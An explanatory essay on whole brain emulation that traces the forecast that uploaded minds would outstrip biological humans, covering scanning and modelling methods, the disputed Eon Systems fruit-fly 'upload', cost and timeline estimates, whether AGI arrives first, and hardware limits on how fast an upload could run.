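# Would uploaded minds quickly outstrip biological humans? Digital speed, takeoff and the balance between rivals

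## What does the claim about uploads say?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind on a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as the brain would. The running software mind is called an upload (some authors write "emulation" or "em"). Nobody has made a human upload. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea for decades, mostly because of a forecast that uploads would think much faster than people, multiply by copying, improve their own software and far outstrip biological humans (people who still run on their original brains), within months in the boldest versions.

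The forecast is a chain of separate claims, and a person can accept the first few without accepting the last. Several of the claims depend on how an upload would be created.

### Making an upload

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, divides emulation into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model.

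The scan would probably destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for animals in which researchers fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image them under an electron microscope. Most participants in the 2007 workshop behind the Oxford roadmap thought a human upload would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Researchers can't determine how the cells behave from anatomy alone, so they also need recordings of activity from living brains.

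The next step is translation, in which software traces each neuron through the stack of images and finds its synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Modellers then give every component a rule for how its state changes from moment to moment. They don't need a theory of how the whole brain works, which is why uploading appeals to people who expect that the brain will not be understood for a long time. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), likened uploading to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program so long as she understands the language it is written in.

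The comparison holds only if the brain has a level of detail below which finer events no longer matter individually. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation. That level might be the synapse, with a simple rule replacing the chemistry inside it. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

Finally, the model has to run, and it needs a robotic or virtual body with a world around it. Hanson thought that an upload without any connection to the world "would likely go crazy or attempt suicide". Crude eyes and fingers might be enough for an upload who works as a novelist or mathematician.

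An emulation, as the term is used here, reproduces what a system does by reproducing the causes inside it, whereas a simulation only has to reproduce the behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns in text, trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably produce an invented answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

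How good the copy must be depends on its purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom list grades of success. At one grade, the model shows the full range of human behaviour and learning but doesn't reproduce a particular person. At a higher grade, it keeps most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain was scanned, and at a still higher grade, it can fill a normal human job. The economic forecast assumes that uploads can work, so the ability to do a job is what matters for it. A generic model that could learn a trade might serve nearly as well as a faithful copy of a trained adult, though somebody would have to teach it first.

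### What a software mind could do that a brain cannot

The most obvious difference is speed. An upload's speedup is its subjective time (the time it experiences) divided by the calendar time that passes. At a speedup of 1,000, a subjective year takes about nine hours. An upload could also run slower than a biological human. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an upload running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory. So, leaving memory aside, the computers that run one upload at a speedup of 1,000 could instead run about a thousand uploads at ordinary speed.

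Uploads could also keep backups. If an accident destroyed an upload's hardware, somebody could install the latest saved state on a new machine, and the upload would lose only the time since the save. Copying is the same operation with the original still running. Hanson regarded it as the most dramatic difference. At the moment of copying there are two identical minds, which then drift apart as their experiences differ. A copy of a contract lawyer would already have the lawyer's skills, so nobody would have to pay to raise it or send it to law school.

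Last, an upload's software can be edited. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, suggests that an upload might imitate the effects of drugs or neurosurgery on its own emulated neurons, test each change on thousands or even millions of copies, and keep the changes that worked. He also describes an unsettling remedy for fatigue, which he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman: save a worker while she is rested, run her until she tires, delete her, and start again from the saved state. But Sotala expects self-modification to be harder for uploads than for artificial minds designed to be easy to modify. If people port a mind without understanding how it works, they will not know how to improve it.

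The claim does not depend on whether an upload has experiences, because workers affect an economy through what they do. Hanson pointed out that an upload would behave as though it had feelings whether or not it had any, because it reproduces the behaviour of a brain that has them. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise hold that an emulation good enough to do a human job requires no strong metaphysical assumption.

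Whether an upload would be conscious is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, contrasts biological theories, on which no upload could be conscious, with functionalist theories, on which the right causal organisation is enough. He leans towards the second. He treats whether the upload would be the same person as the original as a further question. If a scan left the original Dave alive beside his upload, Dave's friends would naturally think of the original as Dave and the upload as a copy. Chalmers asks why killing the original should change that, and says he is unsure.

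These questions affect the forecast only through recruitment, because people who regard a destructive scan as death will not volunteer for it. Hanson argued that uploads would displace other workers even if very few people volunteered, because each volunteer's upload can be copied to make any number of workers.

### Superintelligence in three forms

Much of the writing on uploads borrows its vocabulary from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online reading group on the book, reproduces the definition of a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished.

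A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is an upload. In the passage quoted by Milan (2024) in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an upload at a speedup of 10,000 can read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a speedup of a million it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The last figure is about right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over 900 years. Bostrom also says that the 10,000-fold mind would watch a falling teacup for several hours. That is too long for a drop of one metre, which takes just under half a second, or about an hour and a quarter for the upload.

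A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. To meet the definition in *Collective superintelligence*, an online encyclopaedia entry, the whole must vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Among uploads, the natural candidate is a superorganism, which Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes as a group of related copies that acts as one agent and whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for it. A million copies of one engineer that all trust each other completely would be a modest version.

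A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, however long they take. The usual analogy is the gap between people and other animals. For an upload, this would mean gaining new mental faculties. Sotala discusses a "codic cortex", proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his work on self-improving AI. This brain region would let an upload perceive the structure of computer code as directly as the visual cortex lets people perceive objects.

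The first two forms need only more or faster hardware to run a mind already known to work, while the third requires redesigning the mind. Bostrom raised the possibility, in a passage reproduced in *brain emulation*, that uploads would surpass humans only in speed and numbers, without achieving quality superintelligence. But he also thought that any of the three forms could eventually lead to the others. A mind with a thousand subjective years to study neuroscience has a decent chance of finding improvements.

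### The chain of claims

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level digital minds and minds or societies far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, a slow one years to decades. The forecast that uploads would outstrip biological humans has six links:

1. Uploads become possible.
2. They run faster than people.
3. They multiply.
4. They improve themselves.
5. Biological humans lose economic and military weight.
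6. No rival can reverse the change.

The claim that uploads would outstrip humans, with no date attached, requires that uploads be possible and that they multiply, but not that they improve themselves. A population of N uploads with an average speedup of s lives through N × s subjective years in each calendar year. A million uploads at a speedup of 1,000 therefore do as much thinking, measured in subjective time, as a billion at ordinary speed. Because numbers can substitute for speed, a large population of uploads no faster or cleverer than their originals might still come to do most of the world's work over a few decades.

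The fifth link is a separate step because thinking more does not guarantee producing more or winning wars. Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence* (not the later book), called human brain power arguably "the chief rate‐limiting factor in the development of human civilization". If he is right, extra thinking soon leads to more output and better weapons. If factories, raw materials or slow experiments limit progress instead, uploads could out-think biological humans for a long time before outproducing them. Hanson expected total wealth to rise, so that biological humans with property could grow richer even as their share of the economy shrank.

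The "within months" version of the claim requires much more. Speed becomes necessary. Six months at a speedup of 1,000 give each upload 500 subjective years, enough for long projects in which every step depends on the one before. A thousand uploads at ordinary speed have the same total thinking time, but only six months in which to take those steps. The uploads' capacity must also grow before new factories can increase it. Better software could make this possible, in which case self-improvement is necessary after all. So could a hardware overhang, meaning that more computing power is already available than the first uploads need. Sotala notes that even very fast researchers designing faster computers may have to wait for somebody to build the machines.

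The last link has a weak sense and a strong one. The weak sense is that nobody stops the uploads, as governments might by banning copying or switching the machines off. Every version of the claim requires this, and Hanson's forecast explicitly supposes that nobody forcibly prevents willing uploads from making copies. The strong sense is that even other uploads could not catch up with the first group. Neither "outstrip" nor "outstrip within months" requires this, because uploads as a class could overtake biological humans in one summer while a hundred rival companies of uploads stayed level with each other. The strong sense matters to a different worry, that one group might gain a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to impose its will on everyone else.

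### Who accepts which links

Shulman takes the argument furthest. He expects cheap copying to favour tightly coordinated superorganisms, which could grow quickly and might give one group a decisive lead. Yudkowsky made a related argument about AI, that a single artificial mind could soon improve itself from very limited to vastly superhuman. He and Hanson debated it in 2008, with a guest post from Shulman, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published the exchange as a book (MIRI 2013). In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treats Shulman's paper as an additional argument for Yudkowsky's conclusion, a world ruled by one powerful mind.

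Hanson also expects fast growth, but he expects it to be spread across a competitive economy of many uploads and owners, where copying drives wages down and no single group rules. In 1994 he wrote of "a sharp transition to an upload-dominated world". He and Shulman disagree mainly about the strong sense of the sixth link.

Other writers doubt that uploads would start a takeoff, or question how fast it would be. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports an objection from the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that an emulation would have to go down to the level of molecules and that the project is therefore infeasible. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes, quotes a passage in which Bostrom thought it fairly likely that artificial intelligence would arrive first even if brain emulation advanced quickly. He reasoned that engineers could build AI from partial brain emulations,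 which are working models of some aspects of a brain but not of a whole person. He also gave a reason why a takeoff that began with uploads might be slower than one that began with AI. An emulation uses computing power less efficiently than a purpose-built AI can, so by the time the first upload runs there may be less idle hardware for its copies to use.

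## How close is a human upload, and would other AI come first?

As of late 2026, the evidence on whether uploads are possible comes from very small animals. The largest brain with a complete connectome (a map of its neurons and the connections between them) is a fruit fly's. The FlyWire Consortium finished that map in October 2024. It contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from March 2026. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. In June 2026, *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system. Earlier maps left out how the brain interacts with the rest of the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

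Researchers have mapped only samples of mammal brains. The MICrONS consortium, which published its main results in 2025, recorded the activity of neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain and then traced the wiring of the same tissue. Schons writes in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that this is about one five-hundredth of the brain and that people are still correcting the tracing. He led the project behind the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, and the essay uses the report's findings to estimate budgets and dates. He also describes a US National Institutes of Health project that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

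### The price of a mouse brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated what it would take to map all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

Proofreading takes so much work because tracing software breaks one neuron into several pieces or fuses two into one, and a person has to find and repair each error. Schons puts the time at 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has more branches. At those rates, a fly brain would take about 30 working years to proofread and a mouse brain more than a million.

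Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough, and he credits three advances. Expansion microscopy uses a polymer to swell the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size, so ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. Fluorescent dyes can then show which proteins are where, whereas an electron microscope produces only grey images. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, has developed protein "barcodes" that make each neuron light up in its own colour, so software is less likely to confuse neighbouring neurons. Google Research's tracing tool PATHFINDER, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, rejects joins that don't look like part of a real neuron. It reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which alone would cut the Wellcome figure for proofreading to between $90 million and $260 million.

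But the new estimate is a forecast that assumes a steep fall in costs. A budget of $100 million for 70 million neurons works out to about $1.40 per neuron, while Schons puts today's cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron. Later in the same essay, he gives a figure in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for the first mouse map and tens of millions for each later one, assuming proofreading becomes almost fully automatic.

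He multiplies by a thousand and gets about $100 billion for the first human map. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, puts the imaging alone at perhaps $4 billion, if somebody combines expansion microscopy with faster optics. Its author used the AI model Claude for many of the calculations. Both estimates treat mapping as a problem of scale and money, but the rest of the work is harder to price.

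### Why a wiring map is not an emulation

Biologists published the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm. Sceptics often cite this, and it does show that a wiring diagram isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that emulation can't work, because the worm thrashes about and is hard to study. Schons reports that the best recordings capture about half of its neurons when researchers hold it still and less than a third when it moves freely.

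Those recordings matter because a wiring map leaves out most of the values a brain model needs. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one excites another or how soon a neuron can fire again. These properties depend on chemistry, such as the types of receptor at a synapse, and electron microscopy captures little of it. Even a simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable values. Modellers would like to set them by observing real neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Optical microscopes can record a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, which gives about 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain would need 14 billion readings a second and a human brain 17 trillion.

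Recording neurons' activity is often not enough either, since different settings can produce the same activity. Researchers then have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes. Nobody expects to do this across a living human brain. Researchers hope instead to learn, from animals small enough to record, how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its behaviour, and then to apply what they learn to scans of dead human tissue. Schons calls the approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored".

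Another problem is plasticity, the way a brain changes as it is used. The memo on the AI transition separates this problem by timescale. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and the equations for this are decades old and well tested. Synapses strengthen or weaken for a few seconds after heavy use. The changes become lasting over minutes to hours, and synapses form and disappear over days to weeks. The slower the change, the more it depends on molecular machinery that biologists understand poorly. They can't watch these changes at full resolution, because the methods that resolve every synapse destroy the tissue and so give one snapshot per brain.

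Most existing models avoid the problem by keeping every synapse fixed. According to the memo, such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories. This matters for the economic forecast because an upload that couldn't remember instructions from earlier in the day couldn't hold a normal job.

Getting the slow rules almost right may not be good enough. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, though neither rewires the brain. The memo's author infers that an upload with slightly wrong rules would be recognisable but changed, roughly like a person on a long course of some drug. He estimates that measuring the rules in cultured neurons would cost about $100 million if a million measurements are enough and $5–10 billion if it takes a hundred million. Nobody knows how many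 are needed. Most of the cost would be for the first upload, since later ones could largely reuse the rules.

A simulation can also be the size of a human brain without being a copy of one. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, far slower than real time. They had no human connectome, so they extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one team member's brain. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which is between a tenth and a fifth of the real number.

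### Eon Systems' fly

On 8 March 2026 the head of Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, announced that his company had uploaded a fruit fly, something nobody has done with the worm. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the result "a real uploaded animal". In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats, while flickering dots beside it represent brain activity.

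Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which followed two days later, explains the mechanism. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in a model of the brain, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. The software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from a real fly's brain towards its body, and converts it into commands such as "turn" or "groom". The simulated body moves for 15 milliseconds, the fly's surroundings change, and the loop starts again. The team assembled most of this from other laboratories' published work.

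| Part | Copied from real flies | Added by people |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Wiring of about 140,000 neurons | A simplified firing rule |
| Vision | Wiring of the pathway that detects motion | Settings trained on a visual task |
| Body | Shape, from an X-ray scan | Simulated joints, forces and contact |
| Walking | Real gait, as a pattern to imitate | Controllers trained in advance |
| Link from brain to body | Known roles of a few descending neurons | Hand-chosen strength of each neuron's effect |

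Under the firing rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire, each digital neuron adds up the signals it receives, the total drains away over time, and the neuron fires if the total reaches a threshold. The simulation largely omits hormones, hunger, learning and the roughly 15,000 neurons of the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. In a living fly, those neurons turn a command to walk into the movement of six legs. In the demonstration, the pretrained controllers do this instead. Eon concedes that the activity of its visual model is "somewhat decorative", since it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

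Neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded" more than to the engineering. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the body can already walk and groom, so a short script could replace the connectome (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and the video would look much the same. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

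In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of the roundworm's nervous system to the same kind of fly body that Eon used, and trained the combination until it walked. The comparison with Eon is loose, because Brunton's team trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, whereas Eon describes hand-chosen links to controllers that could already produce walking (although The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward). Still, if a worm's wiring can make a fly walk, a walking fly is poor evidence that anyone has emulated a fly's brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed, telling The Transmitter that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

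Better evidence for the value of wiring came before the video, in 2024, when Shiu and colleagues published the brain model without a body. When they stimulated its taste neurons, activity spread through the connectome to the neurons that control feeding, and the pattern matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. So wiring plus a crude firing rule can predict how some circuits behave. Schons adds that the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere. In the announcement, Andregg claims "91% behavior accuracy" without saying what the percentage measures, and the figure does not appear in the technical account.

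The Carboncopies Foundation, in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, proposes a stricter test. An emulation should be judged by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, including when the fly is idle, rather than by whether it reaches the banana. The test could use the fly's internal compass, a bump of neural activity that tracks the direction the fly is facing.

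### How much detail is enough?

Eon is betting that a coarse level of detail is enough for its fly. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels, from coarsest to finest. The first three describe the brain as a set of computing modules, as connected regions, or as populations of neurons with averaged activity. The fourth has individual spiking neurons, which is roughly where Eon's model sits. The fifth adds the electrical state of each cell's membrane and its ion channels, the sixth the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules, and the seventh proteins and gene expression. The last four add, in order, the states of protein complexes, the positions of those complexes, the random behaviour of single molecules, and quantum effects. The experts at the 2007 workshop mostly expected the level of detail needed to be between the fourth and the sixth.

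Nobody has settled the matter since. Zanichelli and colleagues list features whose importance is still poorly understood: direct electrical junctions between neurons, particular proteins, the non-neuronal cells called glia, and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once. They regard the question as empirical and propose collecting every kind of data from worms, fly brains and larval zebrafish, building detailed emulations, and finding out which details matter.

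Scanning a person before knowing how much detail an upload needs would be reckless. The scan would destroy the brain, so if an unlabelled molecule turned out to matter, nobody could go back and measure it. Finer detail is also harder to capture. Expansion microscopy can label about four to six kinds of molecule in one imaging pass and perhaps twenty over several rounds of staining, but Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds.

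The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, doubts that anyone can choose the level without first settling what a mind is. He grants that a belief may be whatever plays a belief's role, which is to be caused by perception, combine with desires to produce action, and serve as a premise in reasoning. A system that copied all those relations would then have beliefs, whatever it was made of. He finds this much less convincing for experiences, such as seeing green, and for motivation. If a biological theory of consciousness is true, the neurochemistry that a connectome omits may be essential to experience. The objection that minds need bodies doesn't worry him much, because anyone able to copy a whole brain could supply a virtual body far more easily.

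Mandelbaum's doubt about experience doesn't affect the economic forecast, but motivation matters because employers need workers who want to finish the job. If copying the wiring alone failed to reproduce motivation, the failure would show in the emulation's behaviour, and researchers would learn that they needed to copy the brain in finer detail. His argument is therefore strongest against the idea that a connectome is enough. It may not rule out emulation at some finer level, though that would take more resources. He thinks a molecule-for-molecule copy would be out of reach even by 2064, the year by which Sandberg had put the chance of whole brain emulation at 50 percent.

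### When a human upload might arrive

Schons expects that within three to eight years there will be an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's. If that works, his optimistic guess is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, similarly says a human simulation is "likely a few decades away".

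Even an emulation built in the late 2040s would not be a copy of a particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. According to the memo, they would probably also have fixed synapses and so be unable to learn. Such emulations fall below every grade that could do a job, so the uploads in the economic forecast would come later still. Eon expects faster progress, calling brain emulation "an engineering sprint", but its fly emulation gives little reason to revise the dates.

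The memo puts funding for brain emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, against hundreds of billions for AI, and Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on emulation. A fly's brain was mapped in 2024, and the 2026 map of a whole nervous system was still of a fly. On the forecast the memo uses, the world's stock of AI computing power more than doubles in 2026 alone, from the equivalent of 18 million Nvidia H100 chips to 40 million. The memo's author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, probably within five to ten years. Even if AGI took a decade longer than that, it would still arrive before a human upload.

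### Partial emulations and the order of arrival

Brain research might help AI to arrive first. Bostrom expected engineers to build AI from partial brain emulations, and *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives this as a reason to oppose the field. An upload needs many components, which will arrive at different times and in rough versions first. A laboratory that works out how neurons in the cortex learn, but not how hormones shape mood, can't run a person. But it may have a learning method that AI companies can use, and they have far more money and engineers. To avoid this, an emulation project would have to stay secret for many years or jump from almost nothing to a whole person.

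Machine learning adds to the problem, because a team that doesn't know a biological rule may be tempted to train its model until it performs well. Training would find a rule that works, but it may not be the one human brains use. The resulting model might act like a person for half a minute and then drift into something more capable and less human. Recordings of brain activity could also serve as training data, much as text does for language models. Laboratories would collect such recordings for decades before anyone ran a whole person, and someone would very likely try to train AI on them.

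Connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, may be an exception. A reply to the LessWrong essay accepts most of its case but defends whole-brain connectomics as both part of emulation research and beneficial, and links to Steven Byrnes's 2023 post, *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. Treating maps separately is plausible because a wiring map doesn't contain the brain's learning rules, and evolution fitted the wiring to biological neurons, so engineers who use very different artificial neurons might gain little from copying it. This argument is weaker for recordings of brain activity, which an AI could imitate without anyone understanding the neurons.

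No one knows how large the effect would be. The memo estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. That calculation comes from an appendix that Claude mostly wrote, according to the LessWrong version of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. It also concerns a modest sum spent now, while the objection is about a project that has nearly succeeded. But the gap between the two timelines is enough to support the forecast that AI comes first, even without any effect from partial emulations.

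The memo estimates that AGI, once it existed, would take about a year or more to produce uploads. AI could do the tracing and design the experiments, but cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can test them. A trial on a mouse would take another two to four months, as would a human scan, and each step mostly has to wait for the one before. If everything worked the first time, the total might be six months. Its author doubts that a superintelligence could find a quicker way to scan, since the scan must extract petabytes of detail from a brain's whole volume at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. But he says he hasn't tried very hard to think of alternatives, so his doubt is a weak basis for ruling them out.

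If that order is right, uploads against biological humans may be the wrong comparison. The first uploads would enter a world that already had digital minds which could be copied and run fast, and which might have taken over much of human work. Biological humans could have lost their economic importance before any upload existed, leaving uploads to compete with AI instead. According to the memo, they would compete badly, because each would need enormous computing power and much of a brain serves purposes unrelated to abstract thought. Uploads might still be in demand where somebody wants a specific person and not just good work.

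If other advanced AI came first, the last step of the forecast would change too. Governments might be too slow to stop a population of uploads, but AI systems, or the people controlling them, might be fast enough. These systems could also help one group of uploads by designing its hardware or editing its software, and the group's strength would then come largely from its AI.

Uploads could still come first if AI progress stalled for decades, if emulation research received funding on the scale AI does now, or if governments halted advanced AI while emulation went ahead. The memo gives a rough guess of 10 percent for the chance that geopolitics would allow such a halt, even if uploads prove useful for safety.

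## How fast could an upload think, and what would the speed buy?

Claims about the speed of uploads usually start from physics. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, while signals in computers travel at about 200 million metres a second, two million times as fast. Neurons also fire slowly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) cites a rule of thumb that human neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so a brain can perform at most about 100 sequential steps in that time. By his figures, an ordinary processor in 2013 performed about a billion sequential steps a second, ten million times as many.

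These ratios set only an upper limit, because an upload can't think faster than signals pass between the parts of its computer. Its actual speed also depends on how much computation the simulation needs. A brain's 86 billion neurons all operate at once, while a processor handles simulated neurons a few at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simple firing rule in Eon's fly takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the ion channels in a cell's membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Each neuron also has thousands of synapses, which add more operations.

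A larger computer also lowers an upload's maximum speed, because signals have farther to travel. A brain is about 17 centimetres long, and a signal on its fastest fibres crosses it in 1.7 milliseconds. A signal crosses a 170-metre data centre in a little under a microsecond. An upload spread over that building could therefore send signals from end to end about two thousand times faster than a brain, compared with two million times faster if the computer were the size of a brain.

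### From computing power to speedup

A more useful estimate comes from a simple formula:

speedup ≤ usable computing power ÷ computing power needed to emulate one brain in real time

"Real time" means one second of the emulated brain's activity takes one second to compute. The available computing power is fairly easy to estimate. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, xAI's Colossus cluster had 100,000 H100 chips and a theoretical capacity of over 10^20 operations a second, and xAI planned to roughly double it. A cluster of 200,000 such chips could therefore, in theory, do about 2 × 10^20 operations a second.

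The computing power needed to emulate a brain is far less certain. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates run from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on how much biological detail the emulation must include. Their roadmap's workshop participants considered three levels of detail most plausible, for which AI Impacts (2015) lists figures of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25.

| Finest detail in the emulation | Operations a second for real time | Highest speed on 200,000 chips | Calendar time for one subjective day |
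|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 200 times human speed | 7 minutes |
| Electrical state of membranes and ion channels | 10^22 | 2% of human speed | 50 days |
| Neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 0.002% of human speed | 137 years |

The figure of 10^18 may be too low, because the roadmap's inputs of 10^15 connections, ten operations for each and a thousand updates a second multiply to 10^19. That would reduce the upload's speed from 200 to 20 times a human's. The 10^22 figure matches its inputs, which are 10^15 short segments of neuron, a thousand operations for each and ten thousand updates a second.

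An upload's speed depends much more on the simulation's level of detail than on the size of the computer. Simulating ion channels instead of just spiking neurons slows the upload by a factor of at least a thousand, and a somewhat bigger cluster could not make up for that.

Zanichelli and colleagues also worked out an intermediate case, in which each neuron has five segments and synapses change for a few seconds after use. They concluded that a human brain modelled this way would need a cluster about as capable as Colossus, which suggests a speed near real time. But their model leaves out the lasting changes in synapses that form new memories, so an upload that could learn a job would need more computing power.

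### Why a real upload would run slower

The formula uses theoretical peak processing power, which assumes that every chip always has the data it needs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between chips, not arithmetic, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. Every two years, peak processing power has grown about threefold, while the rate at which chips can read their memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips only 1.4-fold.

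The emulation that the formula puts at 200 times human speed could run far slower, because its chips also have to read the connections from memory. If it has 10^15 connections and stores eight bytes for each, it needs 8 petabytes, or 40 gigabytes on each of the 200,000 chips. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading 40 gigabytes takes about 12 milliseconds. A program that read every connection for every simulated millisecond would therefore run at about a twelfth of human speed.

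A better program would read a connection only when a signal arrives at it. Many neurons in the human cortex fire only about once a second, so this would cut the amount of data read roughly a thousandfold and raise the limit to about 80 times human speed. The real figure would be lower, because chips read scattered pieces of data less efficiently than continuous blocks.

The chips also have to exchange signals. At 200 times human speed, the cluster has five microseconds to compute each simulated millisecond and deliver each spike to the chips that need it. At 1,000 times it has one microsecond, enough for a signal to travel about 200 metres, roughly the length of a large data centre. At a million times it has one nanosecond, and a signal travels only 20 centimetres, so the whole computer would have to be about the size of a brain. Engineers could ease the problem by putting closely linked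 neurons on the same chip. Signals between distant parts of a living brain may take several milliseconds, so the simulation would have more time to deliver those between chips.

Extra chips speed up only work that can be done in parallel. A brain's state at each moment depends on its state the moment before, so one machine can't simulate an upload's Tuesday while another is still simulating its Monday.

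Large brain simulations have mostly run much slower than real time. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 simple neurons with 10^15 connections on 27 processors, and simulating one second of activity took 50 days. His program saved memory by regenerating connections when it needed them, which would not work for a particular person's wiring. A year later, Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons in more detail on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, about 5,900 times slower than real time. In 2007 another team, also on a Blue Gene, simulated 8 million simple neurons only ten times slower than real time, partly by bundling signals for the same processor into one message. The Fudan University simulation of 2024 also ran far slower than real time, even with simplified neurons and missing synapses.

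This record is only weak evidence that uploads would be slow. Neuroscientists tend to choose the largest model their computer can hold, and they often need only a few seconds of activity, so they have little reason to make it run fast. But none of these projects ran a brain-sized model even at ordinary human speed.

Hardware will probably improve a great deal before a human upload exists. If the growth rates above continued for 20 years, peak processing power would rise about 59,000-fold, memory speed about 110-fold and link capacity about 29-fold. An upload that runs at 2 percent of human speed would then reach about 1,200 times human speed if arithmetic were the only limit, but only about 60 percent of human speed if the links were the limit. Neither number is a forecast, because 20 years is a long time to extrapolate, but the gap between them shows how much an upload's speed depends on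 which part of the computer limits it.

### One fast upload or many slow ones

Memory limits an owner's ability to run many slow uploads instead of one fast one. The 200,000-chip cluster could do the arithmetic for 200 spiking-neuron uploads at ordinary speed, but at 80 gigabytes a chip it has 16 petabytes of memory, enough for only two of the 8-petabyte emulations. Copies of the same upload could share some data at first, but they would need more separate storage as their memories diverged. An owner short of memory would therefore do better with a few fast uploads. If the chips had plenty of memory but slow connections, many slow uploads would work better because messages between chips would have more time to arrive.

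Sotala points out that computers have recently gained power mostly by doing more things at once, rather than doing each thing faster. If that continues, new hardware may increase the number of uploads more than their speed.

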